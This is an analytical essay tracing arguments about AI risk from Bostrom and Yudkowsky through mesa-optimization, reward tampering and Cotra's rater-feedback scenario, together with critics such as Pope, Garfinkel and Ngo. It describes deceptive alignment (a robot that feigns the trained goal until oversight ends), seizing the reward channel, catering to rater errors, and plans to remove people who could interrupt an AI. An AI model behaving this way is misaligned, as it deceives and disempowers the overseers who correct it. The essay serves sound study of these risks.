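In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered using evolution itself to give an AI human values. The idea has some appeal because evolution has produced a creature with human values at least once. He warned that evolution, like other powerful searches, may find a solution that "satisfies the formally specified search criteria but not our implicit expectations". He also objected on ethical grounds that a breeding programme at all like natural evolution might create and discard vast numbers of minds that suffer.

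Bostrom wrote "a solution", not the best one, so this warning doesn't require the training-optimum claim. His next claim, that people could avoid the risk if they could write a criterion that captured everything they care about, is more doubtful. He added that writing one is the problem they had hoped evolution would solve. But nature's criterion had no such gap, because fitness is what selection selects for, and the result was still a creature that wants sugar. Even a perfect criterion, applied to how candidates behave in a set of tests, would also pass a candidate that behaves well for some other reason, like the robot that looks for green doors.

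Bostrom therefore comes close to assuming goal inheritance here, and the assumption makes his view more hopeful. He may have meant a criterion that covers a candidate's behaviour in every setting, since he warned elsewhere in the book that safety measures can work in one setting and fail in another. No breeder could apply that criterion, because the tests would have to include every situation the AI will ever face.

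### The evolved circuits

Bostrom illustrated the danger with experiments in which a computer evolved electronic circuits and tested each one in real hardware. In one, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a small corner of a programmable chip that could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without the clock that engineers would normally think necessary. Bostrom wrote that the circuit was ten to a hundred times smaller than a human design would have been, and that some of the components it needed were not connected to its input or output.

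His most striking case was a circuit that turned itself into a radio. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution*, of novel sensors, describe the original experiment. Layzell wanted ten transistors to produce a steady oscillation at 25 kHz without a capacitor, the part that normally supplies the timing. For any output above 60 Hz, the score was

a + k · (l ÷ h) · (T − |T − f|)

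Here a is the strength (amplitude) of the output, f is its average frequency, T is the target of 25 kHz, and k is a constant. l and h are the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 readings, so a steady signal scores higher than a wavering one.

The first term rewards any strong output, even noise. Layzell included it because transistors almost never oscillate by chance, and in early trials that rewarded only oscillation, evolution had nothing to build on. With this term, 10 of 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. Their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and its frequency fluctuated rapidly, but it held steady enough during the two-millisecond sample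 to earn a good score.

Bostrom describes this as a "successful solution" that amplified the radio signal to produce the oscillation the researchers wanted, which is more impressive than what happened. He also writes that other circuits "sensed" whether an oscilloscope was monitoring them, wording that could suggest they knew when somebody was watching. Bird and Layzell report that the circuits used the oscilloscope as an electrical path to ground and stopped working when someone unplugged it.

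The corrected story still supports his main point, in one respect better than the original did. The radio circuits were almost certainly not the best available, since a steady 25 kHz signal with a larger amplitude scores higher. So a fairly weak search found something its designers hadn't foreseen, without reaching the optimum. The loophole existed because the search was weak, as Layzell had to reward noise to get it started. Developers often have to reward partial progress in the same way when training can't reach a goal directly, and each such reward is another chance to reinforce something they don't want.

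Evolved circuits could be surprising without being powerful because, like the taste bud, they depended on the conditions in which selection had tested them. When the experimenters replaced the transistors in an evolved oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent. A plan to overcome human resistance would have to keep working while people deliberately changed the conditions.

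Bostrom took another case from Yudkowsky, in which biologists bred flour beetles by choosing the groups with the smallest populations. The beetles came to lay fewer eggs and develop more slowly, as one might hope, but they also ate one another more. Presumably no beetle wanted a small population, but selecting for one had changed their behaviour in several ways that produced it.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

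A search can also run inside a finished program. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that such a search need not be dangerous. In his critique of the Singularity Institute, he accused it of assuming, without argument, that a very capable AI must be an agent, an objection that a LessWrong member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He pointed to Omohundro, whose definition of an AI includes having goals and acting on them.

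Karnofsky modeled his "tool" on Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one. He described a tool and an agent as two-step programs that both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Both programs run the same search, so on this view the danger comes from how the result is used. The tool has no reason to deceive anyone, because neither of its steps is an instruction to bring about an outcome.

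Yudkowsky had written in an earlier post that even a question-answering AI needs goals "in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan how to gather knowledge, pick answers from an immense space of possibilities and improve its own code. Karnofsky found this vague. He said that existing software searches without being an agent, and that a tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it instead of getting it itself.

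In his reply, Yudkowsky identified two places where optimization occurs that Karnofsky's description had left out. The first is the program's explanation to the user. He thought the mathematical equivalent of the English phrase "Describe the consequences to the user" would be something like an instruction to bring the user's beliefs closer to reality. A program following that instruction would search for messages that have the right effect on a person. If its designers scored the messages by how good the final outcome was, the program might do best by telling the user something false.

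The second place is the planner's thinking. People can't find a 20-move solution to a scrambled Rubik's Cube in their heads, but they have written programs that can. To match this ability, a planner would have to do research and write new programs, so it would also be searching for better ways to search. Yudkowsky thought such a planner would be much more useful, and much riskier, than a chess program with a fixed method.

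A later reader objected that Google Maps draws a line on a map by a fixed rule, without trying to change anyone's beliefs or having any concept of a user. This answer works well for routes, because drivers can read maps. It works less well for a plan to cure a disease, which may involve millions of details, because something has to choose which of them to show. Yudkowsky mentioned the program that won a contest to predict film ratings for Netflix, which blended 107 algorithms and whose predictions would be hard to explain. A fixed rule for summarizing the plan to cure a disease wouldn't manipulate the user, but the user might approve a plan that nobody understands.

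Neither man's argument depends on whether the first step finds the maximum. A tool that recommends a route would still differ from an agent that takes it, even if the route were only the second-best.

### Whether Bostrom's search has to find the best solution

Bostrom discussed Karnofsky's proposal two years later and accepted part of it. He agreed that a spreadsheet has no goals and that much software that uses machine learning works as a tool and poses no threat. He then described an extreme case in which the programmer writes only a formal test of success and the AI searches for something that passes. He identified two points at which problems could arise, similar to Yudkowsky's.

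Bostrom's *Superintelligence* warned first that the solution itself could be harmful. If covering the planet with paperclips is "the first idea that the superintelligence discovers that meets the solution criterion", then we get a planet covered with paperclips. An AI that only reports its solutions is not much safer, since a user may carry out a harmful plan without noticing what is wrong with it. This search needn't find the optimum, because it stops at the first idea that passes. A note in the book adds that the situation is essentially the same if the AI has a measure of goodness instead of a pass mark. That search has to compare solutions, but it needn't find the best one either.

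He does need an assumption about which solutions turn up first. Suppose a program draws plans at random, and out of every million plans, nine pass the test as the user intended and one passes in an unintended way. The first plan to pass will be an unintended one a tenth of the time. A computer a thousand times faster will find a passing plan sooner, but the chance that it is unintended is still a tenth. If a stricter test rules out eight of the nine intended plans but not the unintended one, the chance rises to a half. Searching first among plans similar to those people have used before would lower it again. The evolved circuits show that an unintended solution can come first, but we can't infer from them how often that would happen in a search guided by human knowledge.

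The second place is the management of the search. Advanced software might plan how to look for a solution, including how to use its computing power. It might judge such plans by whether they make success likely enough in the time available, which is again a threshold and not a maximum. Bostrom thought the software might "stumble on" a plan that starts with getting more computers and eliminating the people who could interrupt it.

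But the software must also be able to consider actions in the outside world, which Deep Blue could not do, however well it managed its search. Bostrom partly allowed for this, since he thought a machine would probably need a model of the world about as rich as an ordinary adult's even to conceive of a dangerous plan. He also thought that searches at the time were harmless because they were too weak.

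He did not believe that more computing power would soon make them strong. The number of possible plans grows so fast with their length that brute force generally fails. He wrote that known algorithms could probably reach superintelligence with enough computing power, citing Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, but that another hundred years of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) wouldn't provide enough. He was therefore not assuming that automated search finds the global optimum.

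*Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, a reading group's discussion of the chapter, considered whether a strong enough search is more or less the same thing as a goal. One participant was willing to say that Google Maps has a goal, but only about the pixels on the user's screen, which leaves it indifferent to almost everything else. Another observed that people can pause an ordinary constraint solver, look at its state and predict exactly what it will do next, and expected agents to emerge only inside searches that nobody can follow, such as those that use neural networks. Someone later connected this point with mesa-optimization. If the second participant was right, Karnofsky's argument is stronger for hand-written software than for the kind of system that companies now train.

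Bostrom concluded that it may be safer to build an agent on purpose and keep its values separate from its beliefs so that people can inspect them. This advice has held up less well than the warning, because engineers don't know how to train a large network so that its values are in one known place.

### Pope's critique of the evolution analogy

Yudkowsky's later "A List of Lethalities" also draws on evolution. Quintin Pope, Belrose's co-author on counting arguments, thinks evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) mainly argues against the prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly outpace its training, as human abilities outpaced biological evolution.

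Pope objects that evolution works on two levels. Genes build a brain with a way of learning and a set of internal rewards, and the brain then learns throughout its life. On Pope's conservative estimate of two updates a second over 20 years, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while selection adjusts the genes once. When an animal dies, everything it learned is lost. Human culture avoids some of this loss by passing learning on. If only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than the genes do.

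Gradient descent adjusts the network itself at every step, so there is no comparable store of wasted learning to recover. According to Pope, developers could repeat what happened to humans only if they built an inner learner whose own objective doesn't include human values, gave it billions of times more optimization than the outer process gets, and let it run unsupervised. He thought no sane developer would do this, even one who cared only about capability.

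Pope also denied that people's indifference to genetic fitness is evidence about AI. He argued that a modern person is a new training run, rather than a system that trained on the savannah and now operates among chocolate shops. Each brain learns afresh from rewards that include the taste of chocolate, so it is no surprise that it comes to like chocolate.

Pope's critique is right about the person but not about the taste bud, which doesn't learn. Selection shaped the taste bud in one environment, and it now operates in another, as Yudkowsky wrote. His essay mentions both levels, since it describes the taste bud as a sensor attached to reinforcement circuitry. The critique therefore doesn't refute the essay's claim about organisms. It applies to anyone who uses the gap between fitness and human wants to estimate how far a trained network's goals will lie from its training objective. Gradient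 descent has no separate stage in which a network learns from rewards that a slower process selected, and a developer can step in when a network is learning the wrong thing, which never happens in evolution.

The critique also doesn't apply to the evolved circuits. Each circuit's genes specified its wiring directly, and the circuit learned nothing between its construction and its test, so there was only one level of optimization. In that respect the circuits are more like a network trained by gradient descent than like people. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gives reason to doubt goal inheritance, since it produced the program that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Bostrom's passage on breeding an AI is about real evolutionary methods, so Pope's objection to the analogy doesn't apply there, although it does give developers a reason not to choose those methods. Of the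 early claims, his account most weakens the one from 2010 about selection and reproductive values, because if selection mainly shapes how minds learn, what they end up wanting depends a great deal on what they learn from.

Since Pope wrote, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering. A commenter on his essay asked whether very long reasoning on hard problems comes close to meeting his three conditions. Another saw two differences from evolution. Training can respond to what the reasoning contains, whereas an animal's experiences don't enter its offspring's genes. The model also keeps what it has learned about human values, because it doesn't start from nothing on each problem. But this commenter expected developers to give up reasoning in readable language, which would make it harder to supervise. OpenAI's model that learned to cheat without mentioning it also shows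 that a model's aim can be missing from its reasoning even when that reasoning is supervised.

By Pope's test, a model that reasons at length at run time is not an evolution-style inner learner. He advised developers who feared they had built one to look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer process does. Reasoning at run time doesn't update any parameters, and a chain of 100,000 steps would still be 12,000 times shorter than the lifetime of learning in his estimate. But such a model can compare a great many plans before it acts, which is what Omohundro and Bostrom expected a dangerous machine to do. Evolution may be weak evidence about which goals the model will have, but if the model has a goal in the world, the argument from two plans still applies, because it doesn't depend on evolution.

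## How the arguments were restated for trained systems

The argument from two plans requires an agent that already has a goal, and most early authors imagined that somebody had written that goal in. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* describes another way an agent could get one. If a process optimizes a system hard enough, the system may become an optimizer too, and its goal may match the process's objective only for a while. The page calls such a system a "daemon" of the process that produced it, so human beings are daemons of natural selection. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the Arbital page to about 2016 and credits Wei Dai with a similar idea, which he posted to SL4, a mailing list on superhuman AI, on December 31, 2003.

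The Arbital page still mainly concerns a machine that optimizes while it runs. Its example is an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the range of human abilities) that optimizes one of its own internal systems so heavily that a daemon emerges there and takes over. The argument requires heavy optimization, but the result need not be optimal. According to the page, the optimization pressure in all systems of the time seemed too weak to create daemons, and some small networks would probably never produce one "no matter how hard you optimize them". In 2017 Jessica Taylor, who had designed the quantilizer, asked whether daemons would be a problem even for ideal agents.

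### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary machine learning. They called the learning algorithm, usually gradient descent, the base optimizer. A trained model that itself runs a search is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they gave as the opposite of "meta". They hoped these terms would replace "daemon", which they thought made people picture something too human. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a separate agent inside it.

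"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer strictly, as a system that searches through options for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Somebody optimized the bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, and it does so very reliably, but the cap isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. Most image classifiers don't search in this way either, so under this definition a network can do well at its task without having a goal.

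To explain why training might nevertheless produce a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues borrowed Yudkowsky's bits. Suppose training can spend P bits of optimization on a system that will face N situations, each of which calls for different behaviour. Training can tune the system's responses in advance, but it must spread that effort over all N situations. Or it can build a system that does x bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets, which costs training f(x) bits. The optimization that each situation receives is then

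(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose training has a total optimization budget of P = 100, and producing a system that does an amount x of its own search uses f(x) = x² of it. The rest goes into responses tuned to each situation. With two situations, the best x is 1, so nearly all the budget goes into tuned responses. With ten situations the best x is 5, and with 20 or more it is 10, which uses the whole budget. More varied tasks therefore increase the advantage of producing a system that searches.

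Hubinger and colleagues assume here that training chooses the x that makes the total largest. This claim about an optimum is limited, because P is a fixed budget and even the best use of it may give a poor system. The argument also holds without the assumption. With ten situations, a system that does no searching gets 10 bits in each, and any x between 0 and 10 gives more.

A jagged cost would be a bigger problem for the model. If half a search algorithm is useless, a method that moves by small improvements might never build the rest. The paper itself raises this problem, which it calls reachability, and notes that local methods such as gradient descent can miss a very good algorithm if all the similar algorithms perform badly. Because of that passage, the training-optimum claim can't be attributed to the paper as a whole.

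### What the paper assumes about training

Two other passages do assume an optimum. One is a formula for the relation between the base objective, by which training scores the system, and the mesa-objective, by which the system scores its own options:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

θ stands for the network's parameters, π for a policy and E for an expected value. In words, training picks the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective, and the network picks the policy that scores best on its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues state the second half as an assumption. The first half, taken literally, is the training-optimum claim.

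They use the formula to show that training scores the mesa-objective only through the behaviour it produces. In one of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else does. Training rewards a lit lamp. A system whose goal is a lit lamp and a system whose goal is to press the button will both press it as often as they can, so both get the top score. Goal inheritance can therefore fail even when training works perfectly, as with the robot that looks for green doors.

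If a system pursues its goal imperfectly, the goal may be harder to spot. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and which mistakenly believes that removing dirt destroys it. The robot cleans very well until it learns that the dirt still exists.

In the other passage, Hubinger and colleagues assume that after long training on many kinds of task, the system "converges towards behavior that is optimal from the perspective of the base optimizer". They infer that it must have learned the base objective and list three ways it could have done so. Training might turn the base objective into the system's own goal. The system might form a model of the base objective and adopt whatever that model describes as its goal. Or it might form the model, keep a different goal, and behave well only so that training doesn't change that goal,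 which they call deceptive alignment.

One example is a robot on a grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B. It will run five times, and training can modify it after each of the first two runs but not later. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B on the other three.

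Without the assumption of convergence, the conclusion no longer necessarily follows, because a system could indefinitely keep rough substitutes for the base objective and a mediocre score. Deceptive alignment would still be possible, since the robot only has to see that three is more than one. Hubinger and colleagues also say it must care about later runs, know that it is being selected for reaching A, and expect the selection to end. None of these necessary conditions requires an optimum. They argue that deception is also likely, partly through a counting argument that more mesa-objectives fit the training data by accident than match the base objective.

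"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) said that machine-learning systems at the time certainly didn't produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether future ones would.

### A camera pointed at a box

Hutter, who devised AIXI, returned to the subject with Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Their popular account in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, warns that humanity would probably not survive if anyone deployed a capable enough reinforcement-learning agent.

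Cohen described the central thought experiment in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. Everything the agent has seen is consistent with its reward depending on either the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. The agent can test which is true by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens.

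The paper lists six assumptions, which in brief are these:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and is "likely to act rationally according to that understanding".
3. It has no large inductive bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test one hypothesis against the other cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
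6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.

The paper relies most on optimization in its assumption about acting rationally, but even that assumption doesn't require much. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent. If the hypothesis is false, the agent loses 0.6 by spending one step testing it. If it is true, the card gains the agent 0.4 in every step from then on. The test is worth making if the agent plans more than about 150 steps ahead, or about 300 if it thinks the hypothesis only half as likely. An agent that looks ten steps ahead wouldn't run the test, which is why Cohen recommends short-sighted agents as one remedy.

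Without that assumption, the agent might never run the test, and the paper would give no reason to expect it to seize its reward. Cohen grants that a quantilizer avoids the assumption, but suspects that quantilizers can't become very capable.

The paper's agent learns a model of the world and plans for reward by design, and none of the six assumptions is about how well training works. Turner therefore objects that training may not produce such an agent. Cohen's answer does rely on successful training. He imagines dropping an agent into one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To play well, the agent has to work out what earns reward in each game and then do it. Any system that performs strongly across a wide enough range of tasks must therefore be able to pursue reward deliberately.

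This shows that such a system has the ability, but not that it will use it to take over its reward channel. Cohen supports that further step by arguing that a strategy that works in new games would also work elsewhere. One critic replied with a version of the drug example in which a monk refuses narcotics to keep his goals unchanged. Cohen also expects agents to fail to find good policies less often as they advance. This is closer to the training-optimum claim than anything on his list, but it is a forecast of a trend. If the trend stalled, his conclusion would hold only for agents that plan for reward, either by design or because training happened to make them do so.

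### Raters who make mistakes

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra started from a training method she called human feedback on diverse tasks. A company trains one powerful network on many difficult jobs at once, such as writing software and novels, and people's ratings shape what it learns. She assumed that companies would race ahead and make only naive efforts at safety. She also assumed the method "scales far", meaning it would eventually produce a model able to do scientific research and development by itself.

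That last assumption is about how capable the trained model becomes, and a model can do excellent research without being the best that training could have found. Cotra assumes more about training when she predicts how the model will behave. Human raters make mistakes, so a model that does whatever they will rate highly, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", can outscore one that is always honest.

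Suppose the raters misjudge 5 tasks in every 100. An honest model gets 95 good ratings, and a model that caters to the mistakes gets 100. The training-optimum claim alone implies that training ends with the second model. Cotra needs to assume less, because each time an honest answer gets a bad rating, the update makes honesty slightly less likely on similar tasks. This pressure is local and repeated, which suits gradient descent. But it may be weak compared with the pressure from the other 95 tasks, where honesty is rewarded, and the model has to tell the two kinds of task apart. If the model couldn't learn that distinction, Cotra would lose her reason to expect manipulation as the normal result.

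She relied less on goal inheritance. She took seriously the possibility that a model would want reward, but argued that a model with other aims would also have a reason to get good ratings while people controlled it and to take control when it could. This behavior is deceptive alignment, which, as before, requires the model to have long-term goals.

### Yudkowsky's denial

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "A List of Lethalities", which MIRI hosts as *AGI Ruin*. It is probably the best-known short statement of the pessimistic case, and it rejects goal inheritance. Yudkowsky wrote that even with a very exact and simple loss function, outer optimization "doesn't produce inner optimization in that direction". His evidence was again that natural selection produced people who don't set out to spread their genes. He added that nobody has a general method for giving a trained system a particular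 inner property or for checking that the property is there.

His argument therefore doesn't depend on whether training reaches an optimum. Even if training found the best-scoring system, he would object that the score covers only what the system does and leaves its aims undetermined. He also denied that any of the problems was impossible in principle, and thought people could probably solve them by ordinary science if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He expected disaster because the first serious failure would leave nobody to try again, which is a claim about the power of the running system.

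Some critics reject the evidence from evolution because, they argue, natural selection never had one fixed target. In England, for example, dark peppered moths did better while soot covered the trees, and pale ones did better again when the air cleared. These critics say that selection favours particular traits at particular times, and that "fitness" only measures how strongly it favours them. People still want sex, and many want to have children and look after them, much as selection shaped them to. By this reasoning, an AI trained throughout on one unchanging standard should stay closer to that standard than people have stayed to fitness.

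This argument for a degree of goal inheritance, made here by an optimist, gives some reason to expect that a trained system will want things related to its training. But an unchanging standard doesn't distinguish the system that wants light from the one that wants to press the button, since both meet it perfectly.

### Looking back at the classic argument

While some researchers were adapting the argument to machine learning, others were asking what the original argument had been. In a 2018 talk called *How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?*, the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's case relied on abstract concepts, such as goals and optimization power, and on toy thought experiments. He said hardly anyone had connected it in detail with how engineers develop AI.

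Tom Adamczewski's *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk* (2019) identified a different weak point. In the detailed argument from *Superintelligence*, a misaligned AI leads to catastrophe because its abilities suddenly jump far ahead of everyone else's. He observed that many people had since dropped the assumption of a sudden jump but were still worried about AI, and that they had rarely set out the revised argument at comparable length. His criticism concerns how fast AI improves, so it applies equally to designed and trained systems.

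Garfinkel returned to the subject in a 2020 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. He too thought the classic argument depended on a sudden jump. He also thought it treated an AI's abilities and goals as separate, as if engineers would first make a machine intelligent and then have to give it the right goal. In machine learning, the same training shapes both. As a household robot learned to do complicated things, its makers would be correcting what it did, so they would usually notice bad aims while its abilities were still modest.

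Garfinkel asked how a system could learn to plan ahead and understand that it is in training while having bad aims that nobody had seen. Deceptive alignment is a possible answer, since a system's makers can't correct aims that it hides. But a system can deceive them this way only after it has those abilities, so deceptive alignment doesn't explain how its bad aims went unseen before then. The classic texts don't explain this either, because most of them begin with an agent that is already fully developed.

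Richard Ngo, then at DeepMind, tried to rebuild the case for AI risk in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). In his version, people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with ours, and the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. He thought the older texts had argued too little for the second step. Like Shah, he found it uninformative to say that an agent maximizes a utility function. He proposed looking instead at specific abilities and tendencies, such as whether a system plans, whether it understands its own place in the world, and how large and lasting its goals are, and asking whether training would encourage each one.

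Ngo also rejected the idea that an objective function defines what a trained agent wants. He described the objective function as a powerful tool for shaping the agent, alongside the choice of architecture and training environment. Turner later took a similar view of reward, though Ngo remained much more worried about what training would produce.

Garfinkel and Ngo both found that the classic argument has too little detail about how AI systems are made. Adamczewski found that it depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. None of the three based his criticism on a claim that the early writers believed training finds the best possible system. In their reconstructions, the early argument has hardly any theory of training that could include such a belief.

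### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares make the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They explain gradient descent as adjusting billions of numbers until a system performs well, and stress that engineers understand the procedure but not the numbers it produces. They say companies grow AIs rather than craft them. The chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" gives the example of people's taste for sucralose, a sweetener that provides the pleasure of sugar without the energy that made liking sugar useful.

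The book separately argues that trained systems will pursue goals strongly. Training on difficult tasks rewards whatever succeeds, and persisting toward a goal despite obstacles often succeeds. This argument requires training to produce very capable systems, but not the best possible ones. The book's prediction that the resulting goals would almost certainly be fatal to us is weaker. Being unable to predict a system's goals is a reason for caution, but it doesn't by itself show how likely fatal goals are.

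Reviewers mostly disputed that prediction or how fast the story unfolds. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in September 2025 that developers have far more control over training than evolution had over people, and that an AI with somewhat wrong values would not necessarily want to seize power. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argued that the book did little to defend the rapid takeoff on which the older argument relied. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* disputed the claim that the AIs' preferences would be utterly alien.

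These critics don't accuse the book of claiming that training finds the best-scoring system, or trace that claim to the early texts. Such explicit accusations are rare. In the clearest case, a reader commented under Turner's 2024 post that Bostrom had confused "optimized for" with "optimal for". Turner himself accused Bostrom of assuming goal inheritance, an assumption that Yudkowsky and Soares reject as firmly as he does.
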